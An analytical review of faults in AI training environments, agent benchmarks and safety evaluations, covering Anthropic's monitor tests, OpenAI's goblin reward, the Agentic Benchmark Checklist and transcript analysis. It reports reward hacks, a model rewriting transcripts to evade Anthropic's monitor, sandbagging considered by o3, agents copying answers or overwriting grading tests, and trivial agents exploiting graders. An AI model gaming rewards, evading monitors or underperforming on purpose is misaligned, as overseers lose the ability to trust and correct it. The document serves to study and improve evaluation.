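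These results show a weakness in lists organized by symptom. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failures in one practitioner's own reinforcement learning runs, includes such a list. If the reward stays at zero, for instance, one of the first things to check is the code that extracts the answer. This helps when the reward visibly fails, but a silent error produces no symptom to look up. A list for reviewers should therefore be organized by parts of the code, so that they check what each part does whether or not the run looks healthy.

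### Anthropic's review before training

Anthropic checks its training environments for errors before using them. An environment is a task together with the software that runs it and rewards the model. Anthropic looks for places where the instructions and the reward don't match, and for possible reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

Concentrating on reward hacks makes sense. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward programs, concludes that training outcomes depend more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. A grader that rejects a few correct answers at random mostly slows learning, but one that accepts any answer ending in a certain phrase could teach the model to use that phrase every time, even if almost no early attempts contain it.

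Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found and fixed numerous problems in this way, including potential reward hacks. It also missed some, and the model trained on the faulty environments. Anthropic has not measured what share of problems this process catches. The company thinks that errors in its environments may have contributed to worrying behaviour it saw when staff began using the model, such as destructive workarounds.

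A separate check looked for environments in which gaining power or resources would help the model earn reward. None scored highly, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

The review's stated aims do not include checking what text the reward code receives, which may be why the reviewers missed the leaked reasoning.

### A seeded-error test of the monitor

Anthropic also uses an automated monitor to examine the model's episodes during training. Anthropic tested a key component of this monitor on realistic examples of known reward hacks, which amounts to a seeded-error test. The component detected about 90 percent of the kinds of hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe problem had they appeared in training. The share of individual episodes that the monitor would flag could be quite different.

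The misses included:

- an attempt to misuse a tool, which the monitor took for inefficiency
- cases where the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for easy points
- a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it
- a hack that the model's instructions had described as permissible

A reviewer of the environment could have prevented some of these hacks by comparing the task with the grader line by line, which should reveal any part of the task that earns no reward. A good checklist question would be "Which parts of the task does the grader not check?" Using both the review and the monitor could catch more problems than using either alone, but only if they tend to miss different things.

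Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. After one attempt, every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold for severe.

Anthropic considers the second result unrealistic because it does not train its models against the monitor, so they have no chance to practise evading it. This is reasonable, but it depends on the training code keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, and the same training run had failed to keep the reasoning out of it.

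The test covers only known kinds of hack, but it shows how many were caught and which were missed. Anthropic has no such results for its review of environments. It could get them by placing known faults in some environments beforehand and recording which ones the review catches.

### The goblins: a reward that did what its code intended

All these methods work best when the code does something its author didn't intend, but sometimes the code does exactly what the author wanted and the reward still encourages a habit nobody asked for.

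OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the outputs with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

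OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without that personality. One likely reason is that OpenAI also trains models on earlier outputs, some of which contained goblins.

Reviewers would almost certainly have approved the code for this reward. It was meant to encourage playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful. The code violated no written requirement, because nobody had specified that the model should not overuse one kind of metaphor. OpenAI's flipped sign was different because anyone who knew the code's aim could have seen that it did the opposite.

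The comparison used to trace the goblins could be a routine check. A reviewer would compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same task, looking for differences unrelated to the reward's aim. This requires reading many of the model's answers together, because a goblin in one answer looks harmless.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

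## A checklist applied to ten agent benchmarks

AI evaluation code already has a checklist based partly on past mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten well-known agent benchmarks. An agent benchmark is a published set of tasks, such as repairing a program or changing a flight booking, that a model completes by acting in several steps. On some of the ten, a program that did no useful work could get a respectable score.

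### Where the items came from

The team listed the benchmarks on which eight large AI companies had reported their models' results between January 2024 and March 2025, added some that had won academic awards, and studied 17 that test agents. They drew up the checklist from published reports of faults in these benchmarks, good practice in the better ones, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

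The checklist has 43 items: 20 about scoring, 10 about the tasks and 13 about what the developers publish. Zhu and colleagues trace 18 of them at least partly to a known fault, and 17 of those are about tasks or scoring. For example, one item requires the harness to remove all leftover data before it starts a new task. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, had left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a model's code could read them.

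Some other items, in slightly simpler words:

- The agent has no access to the correct answers.
- The environment stays the same after release and does not depend on live websites.
- A search for the right answer in a reply takes account of words such as "not".
- An agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer.
- Somebody has verified the test cases that judge a program.
- The developers report how an agent that does nothing would score.

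An assessor gives each applicable item a 1 or a 0 and writes down the reason.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Most of the items serve one of two tests. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the score is right about whether the agent succeeded. Together they require

$\text{ability} \iff \text{success} \iff \text{positive score}$

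Errors at each link can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task may have a shortcut that lets an agent succeed without the ability, or it may be impossible even for an able agent. A grader may accept a failure or reject a success. In a test for dangerous abilities, impossible tasks and rejected successes are more worrying because they make the model look safer than it is.

It isn't always obvious whether the fault lies in the task or the scoring. Zhu and colleagues use the benchmark τ-bench in their introduction as their example of poor task validity, but in their detailed assessment it passes all ten items about tasks and fails four about scoring. This hardly matters to a reviewer, as long as some item catches the fault.

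### An empty reply that passes

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests whether a model can serve the customers of an airline or a shop while following the company's rules. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The model should look up the ticket and refuse.

The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also searches the reply for required text. In simplified form, it works like this:

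```
def score(database, expected, reply, required_texts):
    if database != expected:
        return 0
    for text in required_texts:
        if text not in reply:
            return 0
    return 1
```

When the right response is to refuse, the expected database is the original one, and the list of required texts may be empty. If it is empty, the function returns 1 even when the model does nothing and sends no reply, because the database hasn't changed and the loop that looks for the texts never runs.

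An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38 percent of the airline part of τ-bench and 6 percent of the shop part. An agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35 percent on the airline part. OpenAI's o3-mini-high got the same score, according to Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, scored 40 percent on the airline part and 9.6 percent on the shop part. A few tasks required text as short as "4", and the grader accepted it anywhere in the reply.

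Zhu and colleagues report errors of up to 100 percent "in relative terms", which presumably means that none of a reported score was earned. That is true of the do-nothing agent's score. For a real agent, this fault could add at most 38 points, since an agent that looked up the ticket and then refused has earned its points.

A reviewer who asked "What score does an empty answer get?" and traced these few lines would have found the fault. One fix would be for the grader to also check that the model looked up the ticket. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommends scoring the process as well as the outcome.

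### The other benchmarks

The website gives each benchmark's score as the share of applicable items it passed. The last column adds the main errors that the paper measured or cited.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Scoring items passed | Task items passed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solves security puzzles | 100% | 100% | None reported |
| MLE-bench | Trains machine learning models | 100% | 90% | None reported |
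| GAIA | Answers research questions | 100% | 60% | None reported |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 67% | 80% | 28 points too low on browser tasks |
| τ-bench | Serves customers | 50% | 100% | Up to 40 points for a trivial agent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs programs | 50% | 100% | About 2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming | 50% | 80% | 100% possible without solving a task |
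| BIRD | Writes database queries | 50% | 60% | Many reference answers wrong |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 50% | 40% | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | 0% | 80% | 31 points too high |

The percentages are a poor guide to how serious the faults are. SWE-Lancer passed eight of the ten task items, but one of its two failures let an agent overwrite the tests used to grade its work. A single fault like that can make every score meaningless, so a reviewer should report the failed items and not just an average.

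SWE-bench Verified uses tests from real Python projects to judge whether a model has repaired an error. One task involves seaborn, a library for drawing charts, which mishandled data with missing values when it fitted a curve. A correct repair drops every data point that lacks either its x or its y value. An IBM coding agent instead dropped the missing x values and the missing y values separately, and raised an error only if the two lists then had different lengths. Suppose the data are:

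| Point | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | missing | 4 |
| C | 3 | missing |

Only A has both an x and a y value. The faulty repair keeps the x values 1 and 3 and the y values 2 and 4. Because both lists have two entries, the code pairs 3 with 4, which is not a real data point. The benchmark's test removes x and y from the same rows, so the remaining values still pair correctly and the faulty repair passes.

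An earlier study, which shares two authors with the checklist, found that wrong repairs passed in about 5 percent of the tasks. Better tests lowered the scores only slightly but changed 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard, presumably because many agents were nearly tied.

KernelBench compares the model's code with a correct program on random inputs. For some tasks, random inputs reveal nothing. One task computes the average of a softmax, a function that turns $n$ numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is always the same:

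$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} = \frac{1}{n}$

Code that ignores its input and returns $1/n$ would therefore pass. The harness also never varied the size of the inputs or their layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues had o3-mini write additional tests, checked them by hand, and found that the reported share of correct programs was 31 percentage points too high.

WebArena had faults in both its text matching and its model grader. One question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the model grader accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which total 53. The grader also accepted empty replies to questions that have no answer, and the text matching ignored irrelevant material around the right answer. Together these faults raised scores by up to 5.2 percent.

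Some OSWorld tasks used live websites, and when the sites changed, the code that checked the results stopped working. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points.

### CVE-Bench: the authors review their own benchmark

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known security holes in web applications, so it is closer to a safety measurement than most of these benchmarks. Some of the same researchers built it and used the checklist to improve it.

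In one type of attack, the attacker learns the contents of a database by making it pause when a guess is right. The harness looked for the pause command in the database's log. But a command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass just by including it somewhere. Zhu and colleagues report that this raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Their headline claim that the checklist cut overestimation by 33 percent in absolute terms comes from this figure.

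The item they cite for this fault requires the benchmark to recognise every outcome that a successful agent could produce. CVE-Bench instead recognised an outcome that an agent could produce without succeeding. A reviewer who took the item literally might have concluded that the benchmark satisfied it. Another item, about outcomes that are too easy to produce, fits the fault better.

In another type of attack, the agent has to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The harness checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. The team became suspicious because agents consistently passed in trial runs. After the team blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 percent.

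The CVE-Bench case shows that people can find serious faults while working through the checklist, but like IBM's trial of the seven questions, it had no comparison group. Some checklist items came from the team's experience with CVE-Bench. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, but the paper doesn't describe an independent search for faults the team had missed.

Both errors made models look more dangerous than they were, which could lead developers to waste effort protecting against abilities their models lack.

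### A worked example with an error of its own

The checklist also asks developers to estimate how much any remaining faults affect their results. To show how, Zhu and colleagues wrote a model report for BIRD, where 11.65 percent of a sample of reference answers were wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong references and $p_0$ the measured success rate, they estimate the true success rate as

$\mu = e + (1-2e)\,p_0 = (1-e)\,p_0 + e\,(1-p_0)$

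The last term counts every answer that did not match a wrong reference as correct, but some of those answers could also be wrong.

The problem is obvious with the do-nothing agent. The same report gives its measured success rate as 0, but the formula estimates a true rate of 11.65 percent. For T5-Base, a small older model, the measured rate is 6.3 percent and the estimate is between 14.6 and 18.4 percent.

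If none of those answers were correct, the last term would be zero. The leading system, which scored 74.9 percent, would then have a true rate of about 66 percent, compared with 69 from the formula. A range of 66 to 69 percent reflects this uncertainty better than either figure alone, though it doesn't allow for chance.

### Who gave the marks

The assessors had not written the code for most of the ten benchmarks, so those assessments count as independent review. Cybench is an exception, because its first author, Andy Zhang, also co-wrote the checklist. It was the only benchmark to pass every item about tasks and scoring. That result may well be deserved, but someone with no connection to Cybench should have confirmed it. The checklist's team invites other people to submit assessments through its website, but the team itself contributed all ten listed there.

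Zhu and colleagues report no measure of how well two assessors agreed. They also give no margins of error, on the grounds that their numbers come from "a single, fixed set of manual annotations". Repeating the calculation with the same marks will of course give the same result, but another assessor could give different marks. Some of the published reasons suggest that this would happen:

- WebArena fails the item about faults in its implementation because a do-nothing agent passes 4.4 percent of the tasks. τ-bench passes the same item, although a do-nothing agent passes 38 percent of its airline tasks.
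- The main text criticises WebArena for using a model as grader without checking its accuracy. The detailed assessment passes WebArena on this item and cites the place where its developers measured that accuracy.
- SWE-bench Verified passes the item about verifying test cases. The reason given is that the tests came from the original projects and that the paper mentions no verification.

Recording the reasons made these contradictions visible but didn't prevent them. A second assessor who compared the reasons with the marks would probably have caught them.

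Other teams have since used the checklist on their own benchmarks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, reports that it satisfies all relevant criteria and confirms that an agent that does nothing scores 0. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) uses the two validity tests, but bases its case for task validity mostly on how its designers classified the tasks, not on attempts to pass them without the intended ability. These self-reviews would not satisfy the aviation objectives that require independence.

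### OpenAI's second look at SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering an older benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the review had missed.

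OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each. A further team checked every fault they reported. In the end, 59.4 percent of the 138 problems, or 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score no more than

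$\frac{500-82}{500} \approx 84\%$

The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, so there was little left to measure.

Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too wide. One task describes a single error, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three. (Both tasks also turned up in an automated audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*.)

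The checklist already covered these faults, with items on whether somebody has verified the test cases and whether every task is solvable, but its assessors had passed SWE-bench Verified on both. They did describe the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong repairs. Because the benchmark had both kinds of fault, its errors partly cancelled out in the average score.

OpenAI's first review was independent and used three experts per problem, yet it missed at least 82 faulty problems. Perhaps a reviewer who has read the original repair, where `get_annotation` exists, doesn't notice that the description leaves it out. The second review used more people and concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing, which gave reviewers a much better idea of where to look. The checklist similarly recommends that developers inspect outliers in trial runs, and warns that repeated failure on easy tasks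 may mean the tasks are impossible.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the solutions. Every model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the description did not explicitly require and that came from a later version of the software.

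The checklist also has an item on measures against this problem, such as a secret set of test tasks, and its assessors had given SWE-bench Verified a failing mark on that item. A reviewer could not have found the problem by reading the harness alone, because the fault is in the model's training data.

### An agent built to cheat

In April 2026 a Berkeley team tried to break eight leading agent benchmarks. The team's agent scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

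A benchmark fails the checklist's basic test if it gives points to an agent that lacks the ability being tested, so the checklist already covered the general problem. The assessors had also used it to find an extreme case in SWE-Lancer. But they had found no vulnerabilities in GAIA or OSWorld, and had passed both on keeping the correct answers away from the agent. GAIA had even passed every item about scoring.

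The assessors may still have read the code carefully. Zhu and colleagues report that GAIA's developers had not published an evaluation harness, so the Berkeley team may have attacked software that the assessors never saw. But the assessors justified many passes just by citing the benchmark's own paper. The assessors' largest discoveries came from experiments, such as running an agent that did nothing or one that replaced the tests.

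A cheating agent's perfect score shows that a benchmark has weaknesses, but the published scores of ordinary models are wrong only to the extent that those models used the same weaknesses, perhaps by accident. Somebody would have to examine the models' runs to find out whether they did. As models become more capable, developers have less reason to assume that the models won't find such weaknesses.

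Developers could easily run a do-nothing agent. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had reported a result for any trivial agent, in its case a search engine.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Even a sound benchmark can give different scores for the same model if people run it differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) after finding two scores for one model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still couldn't tell which score to use.

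Each paper was scored on whether it disclosed five things: the exact version of the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost of the run, and a breakdown of failures. Each item was marked absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

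Four of the benchmarks also appear in the checklist's assessments:

| Benchmark | Reporting items passed, Zhu and colleagues | Disclosure score, Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 92% | 0.30 |
| GAIA | 54% | 0.20 |
| WebArena | 46% | 0.50 |
| OSWorld | 46% | 0.30 |

MLE-bench did best by far on one list and poorly on the other, mainly because the lists ask different things. The checklist asks whether developers published their code, discussed known faults and reported statistical uncertainty. It has no reporting items on cost or on the model's settings, so it could not have caught those omissions. (MLE-bench and OSWorld may also have got too low a disclosure score, because for these two the auditor used only the abstract and the project's public code page.)

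Both lists cover the test environment. The checklist requires it to be reproducible and frozen when the benchmark is released, and its assessors passed MLE-bench on this requirement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that none of the eight agent papers identified the environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. MLE-bench gives instructions for building the environment, but two people who follow them at different times can end up with different software.

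This audit had only one assessor too, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi say so and mark the scores they were least sure of. They think a second assessor could reasonably change two or three of the marks. Even if three marks for the agent papers all moved half a point in the same direction, the average would change by only

$\frac{3 \times 0.5}{8 \times 5} \approx 0.04$

so the low average does not depend on those decisions. The checklist's assessors could have made the same calculation if two of them had marked even a few of the benchmarks separately.

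## Errors in safety evaluations, and who found them

Companies and institutes also use test scores to judge whether a model is dangerous, but few corrections to these scores are public. In most of the known cases, the people who ran the evaluation found the error themselves, and no published account credits a code review with finding it.

### A context limit that was too low

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) corrected some of an earlier model's scores on a set of AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model. The earlier model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used these tasks to rule out the danger that a model could dramatically speed up AI research, since a model that failed them probably lacked the necessary abilities.

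Because of a bug, the evaluation software defaulted to a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. A model that reaches the limit in a long task has to stop or continue without some of its earlier work, so it may look less capable than it is. Anthropic noticed the bug during its evaluations and reran the tests for Opus 4.6.

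In the corrected results, Opus 4.6 made the training program 34 times as fast and passed about 66 percent of the complex tests in a compiler task. Anthropic doesn't print the old scores beside the new ones, so readers can't tell from the card how large the error was.

Anthropic says the changes do not affect its earlier conclusions. This is plausible, because recent models exceed the thresholds on almost all of these tasks, and the company now relies mainly on its staff's experience working with the model. The bug would have mattered more when a model's failure on these tasks still counted as evidence of safety.

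A reviewer might well have approved the default, which was presumably right when somebody wrote it. Like the averaging shortcut in the training code, it became wrong when conditions changed. A checklist could include the question "Which limits does this run impose, and what are the model's own limits?", but somebody would have to answer it again for every new model.

### A penalty that lengthened time horizons

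METR measures the 50 percent time horizons of AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model should complete half the time. METR prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

For each model, METR fits a curve to the results of about 230 tasks:

$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$

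Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, the code that fitted $h$ and the slope $\beta$ to the results subtracted $\beta^2$ from the quantity it maximised. This favoured flatter curves, and METR (2026) calls it a regularization mistake. Regularization, which penalises extreme values, is often useful, but METR had no good reason to push the slope towards zero.

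To see the effect, suppose the results clearly show that a model completes 70 percent of three-hour tasks. Both of these invented curves pass through that point:

| | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.60 | 12.3 hours | 73 minutes |
| Fit with the penalty | 0.55 | 14.0 hours | 68 minutes |

The correction lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. According to tdko, a forum commenter, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to 12. METR's corrected figure is 11 hours and 59 minutes. The wrong estimate had been public for eleven days. The penalty had lengthened the horizons of recent models and shortened those of weak models, which made progress look faster than it was.

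METR doesn't say who noticed the mistake. Its code and data are public, so an outsider could have found it. A reviewer who wrote out the formula that the code maximised would have seen the extra term and could have asked what it was for. The mistake was hard to notice from the results, because a shift of 17 percent is well within the margin of error, which is often a factor of two in each direction.

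After this discovery, METR examined its other modelling choices. In one test, which would work on almost any scoring code, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 percent at a longer task length.

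The code did what the method required, so that isn't a programming error. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, which would also have been reasonable, lowers the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Both changes affect the estimate more than the mistake did, so catching the penalty in code review would have removed only a small part of the uncertainty.

### Repairs to METR's tasks

About five weeks before that correction, METR (2026) had revised the tasks themselves. It removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53, or 40 percent of them in total. In general, the task had a confusing description, was easy to cheat on, or had an error in its scoring. (For 13 of the 53, only the estimate of how long a human needs changed.)

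GPT-5's horizon then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and a 2023 GPT-4 model's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. But METR had also added 73 new tasks, and it attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. These figures therefore don't show how much the faulty tasks had distorted the old estimates.

METR switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks with both programs. Two of the models did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because they were sensitive to its prompts and tools. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, though for most models the difference was well within the margin of error.

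### Refusals, missing packages and a strict grader

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes several other corrections in its survey and argues that evaluators should read transcripts as well as scores.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating models' abilities on a cybersecurity evaluation. The harness had recorded a failure whenever a model refused the task or stopped working on it without explanation. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and someone who gets around the refusal can use the model's full ability. The survey gives no before-and-after figures.

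Transluce, a research organisation, raised performance on another cybersecurity evaluation by 10 percent just by installing Python packages missing from the standard setup. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers.

| What the error affected | Effect | Cause | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on AI research tasks | Not stated | Context limit too low | Anthropic |
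| Opus 4.6's time horizon | 14.5 hours instead of 12 | Penalty on steep curves | METR |
| Sonnet 4.5 on HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks | 16% too low | Scoring bug | METR |
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | 17% too low | Grader too strict | Sayash Kapoor |
| Models in a cybersecurity evaluation | Too low | Refusals scored as failures | AI Security Institute |
| Models in another cybersecurity evaluation | Scores rose 10% after the repair | Missing packages | Transluce |

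Most of these errors made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

### What transcripts reveal

According to Kirgis and colleagues, people found the last four errors in the table by analysing logs. A reader of the code might have missed some of them. When a package is missing, the code may still import it correctly, and only a run shows that the machine doesn't have it. A refusal depends on the model, which the harness's programmer may never have tried.

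*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of such problems. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They examined 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, which uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour a researcher describes.

In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause all of these failures, since agents often recover from such problems and some would have failed anyway. Kapoor and colleagues checked the tool by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged, so they could estimate how often it raises false alarms but not how much it misses.

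Some faults came from two pieces of software that each looked fine alone. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs the agent to return nothing if it can't find the answer. The software around the agent instructed it to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. A reviewer would have had to read both sets of instructions together to notice the conflict.

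Transcripts also show when an agent finds the solution instead of working it out. On AssistantBench this happened eight times, because the answers were available online. In its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found two new ways of cheating. In a task that measured how fast a training program ran, the model moved the work into a function that the harness didn't time. In a forecasting task, the model found the data that the grader would use and trained on it.

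The harness had left that data where the model could reach it, so a reviewer could have found this fault beforehand by asking which files the model could read. But the reviewer would have had to consider every file, while the transcript showed exactly which one mattered.

### A leak that was visible beforehand

Finding a simple error by reading transcripts can also be expensive, because the agent has to be run first. The public code for τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, includes an agent that sees a few worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues ran this agent and later found from its logs that the examples included tasks from the test itself. They had to discard results that had cost a significant amount.

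Comparing the examples with the test tasks before the first run would have revealed the leak. A checklist question such as "Does any test task also appear in the agent's instructions?" would have prompted that comparison.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, particularly as models improve. This argument is convincing for shortcuts but less so for leaks like this one or for a limit set too low, which take less work to find in the code or the data than in transcripts.

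Some errors don't appear in the transcripts. METR's penalty was in code that ran after every task had finished, so a person could have read every transcript and found nothing wrong. Transcripts are also unlikely to reveal shortcuts that no model has tried yet.

Another limit is that some failures are deliberate. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's model o3 considered giving wrong answers on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Reviewers need the transcript to distinguish this from a lack of ability, because the score would look the same, and the transcript shows the difference only if the model writes such thoughts down.

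### Half the tasks in one benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which better models did worse. Then they had two language models judge whether failed runs were the agent's fault, and checked each task by hand.

They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference solution that broke the airline's rules, so an agent that correctly refused to cancel a ticket would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the seat.

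The measure was the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of five attempts. Across 13 agents it averaged 20.8 percent on all the tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. The average on the faulty half must therefore have been

$2 \times 20.8 - 40.0 = 1.6$

percent, so these tasks were almost impossible to pass reliably.

However, this method could only raise the scores, because Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks with very low success rates and told the judges to ignore any run that had passed. An agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the same airline tasks, so some of the 40 percent may be unearned. A review of the successful runs could have shown how much.

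A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after they had finished. This makes it an unusually clean comparison of two independent reviews. One team flagged 25 tasks and the other 24, with 20 in common. Amazon's team had thus found 80 percent of the faults on the other list. If it found 80 percent of all the faults, the total would be

$\frac{24}{0.8} = 30$

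and the two teams together had flagged 29. The estimate assumes that every flag was right and that no fault was especially hard to see. If some faults are hard for everybody, the true number is higher. Still, each team missed four or five tasks that the other one caught, which is a good argument for having two reviewers.

The comparison also shows how uncertain a count of false alarms can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two judges, flagged 33 tasks. Nine were not on Kirgis and colleagues' list, but Amazon's team had flagged four of those nine.

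Even a correct score can leave out information that matters for safety. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same success rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the rules forbade. The fourfold difference comes from only 13 tasks.

### How evaluators check their runs

To evaluate a new model, METR first tries it on a small set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to ability. It then runs about a thousand attempts on a separate set. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that look like cheating, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any change to the score. They also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. In theory, the runs take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

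Anthropic's software checks all transcripts of the AI research tasks for tool failures, faults in the environment, refusals and cheating. In the tests of Mythos Preview, people also examined every run with the maximum score, which protects against scores that are too high. When a model's failure at a task would be reassuring, reviewers should examine the worst runs as carefully as the best.

Transcripts can also be used to check the quality of shared evaluation code. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses as an example the version of Cybench in Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations built on Inspect. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles. The agent works in a sealed-off Linux system with a command line and Python, and has to find a hidden piece of text. The first step is to state the purpose of the analysis, which here was to find out whether the evaluation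 worked as intended. The reviewers also needed to know the full setup, including that the agent had been told the tasks were about security but not that they were a test.

Cybench had passed every item about tasks and scoring in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Kirgis and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still found agents copying the exact answers from solutions published online. Whether agents can do this depends on whether the evaluator lets them use the internet, so the score can be wrong even when the scoring code is correct.

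For questions that require judgement, Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, and reading transcripts until it can be replaced with precise conditions. A person should then label some transcripts that weren't used to write the conditions, to measure how often the automatic judge is right. The judge also needs the agent's full instructions, because without them it can't distinguish a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one.

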